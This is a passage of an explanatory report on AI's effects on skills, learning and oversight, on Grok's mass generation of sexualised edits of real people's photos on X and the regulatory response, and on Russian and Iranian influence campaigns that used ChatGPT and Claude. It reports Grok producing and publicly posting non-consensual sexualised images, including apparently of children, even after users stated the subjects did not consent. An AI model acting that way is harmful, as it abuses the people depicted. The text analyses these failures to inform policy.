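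This is reassuring about lasting damage, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by the last measurement, whereas the Polish doctors were still switching back and forth. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may not have relied on it much. The statistical uncertainty is wide enough to allow a fall from 28.3% to about 23% among the experienced Norwegians, which is nearly as large as the Polish fall.

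Two other studies also offer evidence against deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline, although improvement from practice over that time could have hidden a loss. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that training with the software improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

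The Polish result is therefore a warning that nobody has yet confirmed. Its meaning for patients is also unclear, because the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was practically the same before and after. As for the software's benefits, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that it reduces cancers or deaths.

### A chatbot in maths class

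The evidence from schools is stronger, because researchers could decide at random who got the AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised, then sat an exam without laptops, books or notes. Each exam question closely matched a practice problem.

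One group of classes practised with textbooks and notes. Another had a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third had a tutor version of the same chatbot. These are the scores out of 100 from the preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, adjusted for students' earlier grades and other differences:

| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
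| Tutor version | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores. The 17% drop is relative to the textbook group's low average. It is a modest but real loss of about 5 points out of 100, or 0.19 standard deviations according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026).

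The tutor version differed only in its prompt, the model's hidden instructions. For each problem, teachers supplied the correct solution and a list of common mistakes. The prompt told the model to ask what the student had tried, to give small hints, and never to reveal the full solution.

Since the prompt changed two things at once, either could explain the better exam results. When the researchers asked the plain chatbot "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. But if its mistakes had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam questions that matched the problems it got wrong. For mistakes in reasoning, which were by far the more common kind, Bastani and colleagues found no such pattern. They did find that most users of the plain chatbot asked it for the answer, so copying is the more likely reason they did worse. This matters more now than it did in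 2023, because a more accurate chatbot makes fewer mistakes but students can copy from it just as easily.

Both versions ran on GPT-4, so testing the model alone could not have distinguished the harmful product from the harmless one. The difference came from the prompt, which the deployer writes, and this is a good reason to hold deployers responsible for design choices. Schools and regulators should ask for results from exams taken without AI, because only such an exam exposed the problem here. On practice scores alone, the plain chatbot would have looked like an improvement on textbooks. The students' own judgments were also unreliable, since those who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor version thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

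The experiment covered one subject in one school, and students sat each exam right after practising. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that they had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" (Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period, using data from a commercial maths platform for almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. The study did not randomly assign students, but its result agrees with the Turkish one.

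### People who stop saying "I don't know"

AI can also change how people use the abilities they still have. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five online experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants also had access to AI advice.

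The advice was almost always wrong, and the researchers had arranged it that way. They picked details that people rarely write about online and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that usually made up an answer. Stronger models often got five of the six questions right. With no money at stake, the results were:

| | No AI | AI advice available |
|---|---|---|
| Questions left unanswered (range across experiments) | 17–44% | 1–6% |
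| Correct answers (three experiments) | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Confidence, from 0 to 100 (one experiment) | 30 | 76 |

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was so poor, participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. That is a little unfair to the participants, who may have expected the advice to be right because chatbots often are. It is harder to excuse the fact that people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up a correct answer for a wrong one.

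In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while skipping a question cost nothing. In the first, the average participant would have lost about 8 cents without AI and about 38 cents with it. Where participants had to request the advice, those with money at stake did so less often, and their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17% in one experiment and from 7% to 14% in another. But even with money at stake, people with AI left only 2% to 8% of questions unanswered, compared with 21% to 41% for people without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, and the effect was about the same.

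Nobody has tested whether people stop rejecting advice to the same degree when it is usually right. Following such advice would mostly help, and its occasional errors would be harder to catch.

### Why human oversight depends on skill

Many plans for using AI safely rely on a person to catch its mistakes, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The worry that such plans undermine themselves dates back to at least 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises them, automation leaves people with the hardest tasks, takes away the practice those tasks require, and gives them monitoring work they are bad at. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to AI agents and adds that newcomers may never develop the skills.

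To catch an AI's error, a person needs some basis for judgement other than the AI's own output, and often that basis is skill. People need practice to build and maintain skill, but the AI has taken over the work that provided it. This argument is plausible, but the colonoscopy studies disagree about how much skill people actually lose. The argument is stronger for people who are still learning.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, built a mathematical model of an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors, and decides how much practice to pay for. With the least accurate of three checkers, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the most accurate, it catches 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because staff no longer get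 any routine practice. These figures come from a simulation with assumed costs, so they illustrate a mechanism and don't predict what a real organisation would do. The model's managers cut practice even though they bear the full cost of errors and foresee the loss of skill, because practice is expensive and adds little while the checker works.

### When losing a skill is harmless

One can reply that losing a skill is fine if the tool is always available and better than the person, because the time spent maintaining the skill could go to something more useful. Few people regret that calculators have made them slower at long division.

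Gan and Gan's own figures give this reply some support. Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, and the one with the worst misses 15.0%. It would be a mistake to force people to keep every old skill regardless of the downsides.

But constant availability is hard to guarantee. While their checkers are down, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3% of errors and the one with the worst misses 23.0%. How much this matters depends largely on whether the decision can wait. A clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy until its software is fixed, but a pilot has to land the plane. Errors may also be more common while the checker is down, for example when a software change introduces bugs and disables the checker at the same time. The long-run averages above assume that errors are no more common in those periods.

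A tool can also fail without anyone noticing, so nobody knows to take over. And a tool that is better on average may still not help with some cases. In the 28 colonoscopy trials, the software made no significant difference to how often doctors detected sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer, so doctors still have to spot those themselves.

Retraining people after a failure is often too slow. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above the required skill level until then, they need to start about 37% above it. They can start with less if the organisation has a second, independent checker, can suspend the work, or accepts more false alarms. In the model, if staff may wrongly flag 5% of sound work, 21.5% of errors are caught when the best checker first fails. If they may wrongly flag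 20%, the share caught rises to 50.6%.

### What might preserve skills

The oldest remedy is regular work without the machine. Gan and Gan describe the rules for US nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming, and everyone takes an annual operating test. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Some evidence suggests that such practice helps. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted how well they flew a manual approach better than total experience did, though this is a correlation. Rules about practice also work only if somebody checks. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors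 found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

The Polish study gives another reason to doubt this remedy. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it. If AI caused the fall in detection, working without it about half the time did not prevent the fall, so one AI-free day a week might not be enough.

Tutor-style design has better evidence, at least for learners. In the Turkish experiment it prevented harm without producing a gain, but several other trials have found benefits. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 students in UK schools, in which an AI tutor did at least as well as human tutors, though a human tutor reviewed every message it drafted. *StudentBench* (2026), funded by Handshake AI, found equal gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an exam for admission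 to graduate school. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Kumar and others in which 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI coached them, and improved by almost one standard deviation. In that trial the person did the work and the AI commented on it. It is less clear how to apply this approach to experienced professionals, whose employers usually buy AI to save them time.

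Researchers have tried showing professionals how colleagues handled similar cases. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), practitioners reported that this helped them judge when to rely on the AI and when to trust their own expertise. But these are the practitioners' own impressions, which can be far from accurate, as they were for the Turkish students.

Employers could test people's skills instead of relying on impressions. Gan and Gan propose planting known errors among sound cases and having people look for them without the AI. The test has to count false alarms too, since someone who rejects every case would catch every error. Nobody has shown that testing by itself preserves skill, but an employer could use it to find out whether its staff can take over from the AI. By Gan and Gan's calculation, a test with 100 errors and 100 sound cases can distinguish a team that catches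 half of all errors from one that catches 90%, but it is too small to detect a gradual decline from one period to the next. To detect such a decline, a hospital would have to pool results from many doctors or wait longer between tests.

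## Grok's image editing on X: misuse by ordinary users

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X had the chatbot Grok turn ordinary photographs of women, and sometimes of children, into sexualised pictures, which Grok then posted in public. Researchers put the total in the millions. These people used a product to hurt others, whereas a driver who stops watching the road or a student who copies answers is using one for its intended job, but badly. Thousands of ordinary account holders took part using a feature that worked much as the company had built it, and nobody had to organise them the way a state organises an influence campaign.

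Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X, formerly Twitter. X had offered Grok in various forms since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), and on 29 December 2025 it launched an image-editing feature on the platform. Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026) reported that within days the Grok account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". A chatbot runs that account, so the post is poor evidence of what the company knew.

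### Why it spread on X

Software for undressing people in photographs was already easy to find. The largest forum for sexual deepfakes, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok's images outnumbered the videos in such collections within days. The two counts are not quite comparable, because a video takes more work than a picture, but the gap is very large. Much of it comes from how X made the tool available to its users.

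Users could edit photographs of other people by replying to a stranger's photo, mentioning Grok's account and asking for a change. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and found that 95% were replies. In 97.5% of those replies, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover all requests, only about a quarter or more of which were for images, so the share among image requests could differ somewhat.

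Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the model could not determine whether the person in a picture had agreed to the edit. But X knew which account had posted a photo and which account was asking to change it, so it could have let people edit only photos of themselves that they had posted. A determined user could have evaded this rule by saving the photo and uploading it again, but the rule would still have added a step and kept the altered picture out of the victim's own replies.

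Grok also published the result immediately in the same public thread, so users did not have to decide separately whether to share a fake nude, as they would after making one with a private app. By the time the person in the photo could complain, others had seen it.

Every published picture showed other users what Grok would do. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that users coached one another on how to word requests. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before.

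The whole rise can't be credited to Musk's post, because the feature had been running for only two of the earlier nine days. The launch, the holidays, press coverage and imitation also contributed, and nobody has separated their effects. X had some commercial reason to welcome the traffic. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

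Many users took part, and most of the people they targeted were not famous. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from requests by 8,500 accounts, and only 6% showed a public figure whom the software recognised. But the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that prolific posters accounted for a substantial part of the abuse in data from 7 January, and it found at least partial location data for 20 of the most persistent accounts. Enforcement against prolific accounts could therefore have removed much of the material, though it would have missed the many people who asked only once or twice.

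The Centre for Information Resilience also notes that rival tools with basic safeguards, such as ChatGPT's filter on unsafe requests, have been far less visibly abused, and takes this as a sign that even simple safeguards work. They probably do help, but ChatGPT shows its images privately to the person who requested them, so abuse there would be harder to see even if it were common.

### Estimating the number from outside

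The most quoted figure, three million sexualised images, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January and sorted them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH judged 12,995 of them (65%) to be sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. CCDH then applied those shares to all the images Grok had posted, about 4.6 million, to estimate that 3,002,712 were sexualised, 23,338 of them apparently of children.

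The last few digits of those totals aren't reliable, but the sample was large enough for the main estimate. If the sample was random, the margin of error from sampling is about two-thirds of a percentage point, or 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is much less certain because it rests on only 101 images, and the same kind of calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Sorting errors could affect the results more than chance does. If the software wrongly marked one image in a thousand as a sexualised picture of a child, those errors would account for 20 of the 101 images and 4,600 of the estimated 23,000, but would hardly change the 65%. Missed images would make the estimate too low.

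CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. This definition doesn't depend on consent, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would presumably count. Researchers can't tell from a picture alone whether the person in it agreed to it, and they can't always tell whether the person is real. The sample also doesn't show how many different people were victims, how many viewers saw each picture, or how many images broke the law in a given country. It excludes everything users made in private on Grok's own app and website.

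Others who repeat the number tend to leave out these limits. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reported the estimate as about three million "non-consensual" images. Many surely were, but CCDH did not measure consent.

Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Given this dispute, CCDH's figure would call for caution on its own, but two other teams had counted independently.

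| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images examined | 29 Dec – 8 Jan | 1 – 7 Jan | 25 Dec – 1 Jan |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | 1.8 million | None given |

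The three shares measure different things, so they shouldn't agree exactly. Conger and colleagues counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. Bouchaud looked at clothing but not poses, and the collection began four days before the launch and stopped before most of the surge. Bouchaud also warns against generalising beyond the images collected. Still, any of the three is enough to show that sexualised pictures were a main use of the feature.

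The two estimates differ more for images of children. Bouchaud's software classified 2% of images, about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked those by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. The different dates and definitions may explain the gap, and so may the difficulty of judging whether someone in a picture is 17 or 19. Even at the lower rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 of this kind.

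Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports another count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour during one day in early January. That is about 160,000 a day, well below CCDH's average of 270,000, so daily estimates depend a good deal on how researchers collect the posts.

Users' requests are better evidence about consent than the images themselves. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin read roughly 500 posts and classed nearly three-quarters as requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors. That sample is far too small to estimate a total, but it suggests that the loose use of "non-consensual" was roughly accurate.

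X could have settled much of this from its own records. Instead, Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X*, the company blocked AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, from researching sexualised AI images on the platform. Outsiders can sample posts only while a platform lets them collect the data, and a company has little reason to allow that when the results embarrass it.

### Whether X's restrictions held

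X first limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, on 8 or 9 January depending on the report. The number of images fell sharply, but as Futurism pointed out, anyone who paid could still have Grok undress people. Requiring a subscription does not change what the software will produce, though tying an account to a payment may deter people who want to stay anonymous.

On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*). X also promised to "geoblock" the creation of images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes wherever that was illegal. According to SpaceDaily, it was not immediately clear which countries this meant. A block by location leaves victims exposed to users in countries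 without such a law.

The company said publicly that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. According to TechSpot, it also said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. AFP asked xAI about CCDH's findings and received the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies".

It is fair to punish the users, since they chose to make the pictures, but a user's fault does not cancel the maker's, as the jury found with Tesla. Grok made each picture and posted it from its own account, yet X's stance treats it like a camera or a drawing program. This kind of misuse was also easy to foresee, because nudifying apps were a known problem and xAI had given Grok a "Spicy Mode" for adult content in August 2025.

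On X itself, the restrictions had a large effect. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that people in minimal attire appeared in fewer than 10% of Grok's images on 13 and 14 January, down from about half. X announced its ban on such edits only on the 14th, so it had probably begun changing Grok's output some days earlier. Charging for the feature would reduce the number of images, but not obviously the sexualised share.

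Serious gaps remained. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public. The limits did not apply to Grok's app and website, where users could make far more explicit pictures, including full nudity. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, cites a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

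In later tests, Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images of people after users explicitly told it that the subjects did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This is damaging to xAI because Grok had information about consent that a model usually lacks.

In June 2026 a WIRED investigation found explicit deepfakes of prominent women still on Grok's platform. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI then removed the ones WIRED had found. The Reuters and WIRED findings show that X had not solved the problem in January, but neither outlet measured how common such images were, so the overall number could still have fallen steeply.

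### What Ofcom could investigate

The UK's Online Safety Act covered this kind of case, and the regulator, Ofcom, had the power to enforce it. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk that users will meet illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Platforms must also update the assessment before significantly changing their service, and X might have caught the problem at that point. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

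Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from the site, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom has said the bar for a block is high because of the effect on free expression.

But the Act covers only some chatbots. In a statement of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot if users cannot interact with one another, the chatbot does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot produces. It covers a picture made without an internet search only if users can share the picture with others on the service or if the picture is pornographic, in which case the service must check users'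 ages.

X's duties about illegal content applied when Grok posted a picture on X, but if someone made the same picture alone in Grok's app, Ofcom could not investigate its creation and could at most ask whether xAI was keeping children away from pornography. Three days after the statement, it became a crime in the UK to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. A person using the app could then be committing an offence while Ofcom had no power to investigate the app's role in it.

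Data protection law filled part of this gap, because it applies to anyone who processes personal data, whether on a social network or elsewhere. The UK's Information Commissioner opened an investigation into X and xAI that covers both the development and the deployment of Grok. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes a parallel inquiry in Ireland, where the regulator is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks to people's data as EU law requires.

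Ofcom also ran its own tests. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. This is a sensible way to check a company's claims about its safeguards, and it doesn't depend on victims coming forward.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X, which it had opened nine months earlier. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that Ofcom had found that some accounts could reach pornography on X without proving their age, and that X fixed this at once. The flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case. Ofcom then set aside the duties on protecting children, without making any finding, to concentrate on illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints about it. It was still deciding whether it had grounds for even a provisional finding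 on the central question, and promised another update before the end of the year.

Without waiting for the outcome, Ofcom (2026) warned other technology firms on 9 September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

Some governments acted much faster, using cruder measures. Indonesia blocked access to Grok, and India ordered X to remove unlawful content, punish the users responsible and report back on Grok's technology and governance, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. A block immediately stops users in that country from making new pictures with Grok, and it gives the company a reason to negotiate. It also cuts off people using Grok harmlessly, and it doesn't stop users elsewhere from altering photographs of people who live there. X tightened its rules while several governments, the press and campaigners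 were pressing it, so it is hard to say how much any one of them achieved.

### Three risk reports without Grok

The EU's main tool was the Digital Services Act (DSA), which tries to make platforms find such problems in advance. Each year, a very large platform must carry out a systemic risk assessment, a review of the dangers its services pose to society, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children. It must then act to reduce those dangers. Before launching a new feature that would critically change its risks, it must also send the European Commission a separate report.

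On 26 January the European Commission opened a case against X. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, and whether X sent the report required before launch (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Vergnolle (2026) read the three yearly reports X had produced so far for *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. After examining the legal and technical links between Grok and X, Vergnolle concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and belonged in the assessment either way, although X might argue that it is a separate product from another company. If platforms could choose to leave out an integrated chatbot, they could exempt their riskiest features from review by renaming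 them.

The reports also contained little about the specific danger. They treated protecting children mainly as a matter of checking ages and controlling who could use X, but an age check does not protect a child whose photograph someone else has posted there. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area", yet classed its spread as a "low risk item" because X had controls in place.

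A yearly report could hardly have covered a feature that appeared on 29 December, which makes the separate report before launch especially important. The Commission has not yet announced whether X submitted an adequate one. The timing only partly excuses X's yearly reports, because Grok had been part of X since 2024 and had an adult mode months before the image-editing feature arrived.

The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the DSA's transparency rules, the first fine under that law (Crowdfund Insider, *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions*, 2026). But the Grok case was still open in early December 2026, more than ten months after it began.

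A case against Meta gives an idea of how long enforcement takes. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced on 3 December its preliminary view that Meta had failed to assess or reduce the risk of scam advertisements properly, even though the risk had stayed much the same through its first four yearly reports. The Commission is therefore prepared to judge the quality of a risk assessment, not just whether one exists. But it opened the case in April 2024, so even a preliminary view took more than two and a half years. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

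### The ban on "nudification" tools

An amendment to the EU's AI Act, in force since the summer, added two prohibitions that began to apply on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers AI systems sold for undressing people in images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures against it. A general image editor therefore stays legal if its maker takes adequate precautions. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives abuse detection and safe prompt design as examples. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the rules, with fines of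 up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Individuals can also complain or go to court.

It is still unclear how much precaution counts as reasonable. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. AlgorithmWatch (2026) had asked legislators to specify which systems the ban covers. It had also warned of side effects for open-source AI, where developers can build in safeguards but can't stop others from removing them from their own copies.

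It is also unclear whether the ban covers most of what happened on X. The ban refers to intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, while the research counts included images of people in bikinis and underwear. On a plain reading, a picture that puts a stranger in a swimsuit might fall outside the ban, even if it humiliates the person shown.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed new provisions, since it could have vigorously enforced its existing ones. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, argues that removing images after the harm is done "is not nearly enough", and that the law has to prohibit the tools themselves. Virkkunen understates what the DSA covers, since it already required X to look for the danger before launch. Vergnolle seems to be right about Grok on X, because an additional prohibition would not have sped up the Commission's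 investigation.

The case for a new law is stronger when the tool is a separate website or app that isn't part of a large platform. For example, before the Grok episode, the UK regulator Ofcom had fined an AI nudification site, but for weak age checks, not for creating fake nude images of people.

Those sites are also the hardest to police. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an audit for Indicator, found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still open to users in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten sites drew 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main precaution was asking users to tick a box or dismiss a warning to confirm that the person in the photo had agreed.

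To avoid harming anyone, the auditors tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. No site rejected the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. One morning is too early to judge enforcement. The test also could not prove that any site was breaking the law, because an invented person cannot refuse consent. Regulators would face the same difficulty, so Mantzarlis suggests giving them full access to how the sites process uploads, or a legal way to test the sites with photographs donated by real people.

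Regulators can also act on the companies that such sites depend on. The audit found sites that relied on Cloudflare and Google, and at least two that sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, which Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. Alibaba cannot recall downloaded copies, but an app store can remove an app and a search engine can stop listing a site. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

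## Influence campaigns: misuse by organised groups

In an influence campaign, a government, company or political group tries to sway public opinion or a political decision while hiding who it is. By contrast, most of the people who used Grok to undress strangers in images acted individually and in public, so outsiders could count the results. Campaign staff mostly ask chatbots for ordinary office work, such as translating a document or tidying up an article, so a single request rarely gives them away. AI companies therefore rely heavily on account enforcement, looking for accounts that belong together and banning them.

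On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. Both spread further than such campaigns usually do.

### A research centre run from Russia

OpenAI named the Russian campaign "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of a "Social Research Center" in Latin America. The operators presented the centre as a research platform on the region's Indian diaspora and its relations with India. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the operators recruited local people, who appear to have done their research in good faith without knowing who employed them. OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many of them original work (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With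 Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*).

The operators also produced fake leaked documents and recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) describes a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released another fake, in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

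In Peru, the operators posed as education officials and emailed schools to tell them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a leader of the independence movement, while many Poles revile him because that movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school did so. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

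### Seven journalists who did not exist

The Iranian operators invented seven freelance writers, most of them supposedly American, and sent articles under their names to small and medium-sized outlets. OpenAI, which called this campaign "Bogus Bylines", found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, mostly on world politics and the conflict between the United States and Iran. One of the outlets had nearly two million followers on Facebook.

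*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) traces how a column by one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. It came through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher, David Adlerstein, thought the column suited his readers and did not check who Hoskins was because he trusted PeaceVoice. An editor who did check might have found earlier articles, a biography and several social media profiles, all created by the operators.

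Mina points out that the articles' arguments were not necessarily false. An honest American could have written many of the same criticisms of US policy. The articles deceived readers about their source, so a fact-checker could have approved every sentence without detecting the deception.

The same operators posted batches of comments on social media in English and Persian, with much less success. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that most comments got only a few likes, and many of those likes came from the operation's own accounts. In their internal reports, the operators counted the views of the posts they had commented on, not the views of their comments.

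### What the AI added

Most of the Russians' methods already worked before generative AI, including inventing a director, hiring people who don't know their real employer, and impersonating officials by email. According to NPR, OpenAI compared the research centre to a 2020 operation in which Russians had posed as an independent news outlet. AI-generated fakes made up a minority of the workload. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, but also to translate and edit material and to script the fake recordings.

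ChatGPT was more important to the Iranians. It revised their English drafts to suit each outlet's submission guidelines and wrote the covering emails to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled a lot more with this a few years ago. This is an expert judgement, and the group could have hired a fluent English editor instead. But OpenAI thinks the activity looked like the work of a company running campaigns for paying clients, and such a company would care about the cost of editors.

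In 2024 Ben Nimmo, then an investigator at OpenAI, argued that AI helped these groups write and translate more but did not solve their main problem, which was reaching people in a credible way (Michigan Public (2024)). The Iranian case is a partial exception, because persuading an editor to publish an article depends on writing well and knowing what the outlet wants, and a chatbot can help with both. The operators' comments, which had no editor or outlet behind them, attracted almost no attention.

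AI can also help a group imitate a particular person. Mina describes an Iran-related case that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which an operator gave Anthropic's model Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to copy his style. The operator then used the results in conversations with people who, according to Anthropic, did not know they were talking to an impersonator. A skilled forger could have done this by hand, but more slowly and in fewer conversations at once.

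### Measuring how far a campaign spreads

OpenAI rates influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo published before joining the company. *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings, 2020) sets out six categories, based on how many platforms and communities a campaign reaches and whether it spreads to the news media and policy debates.

| Category | How far the campaign gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
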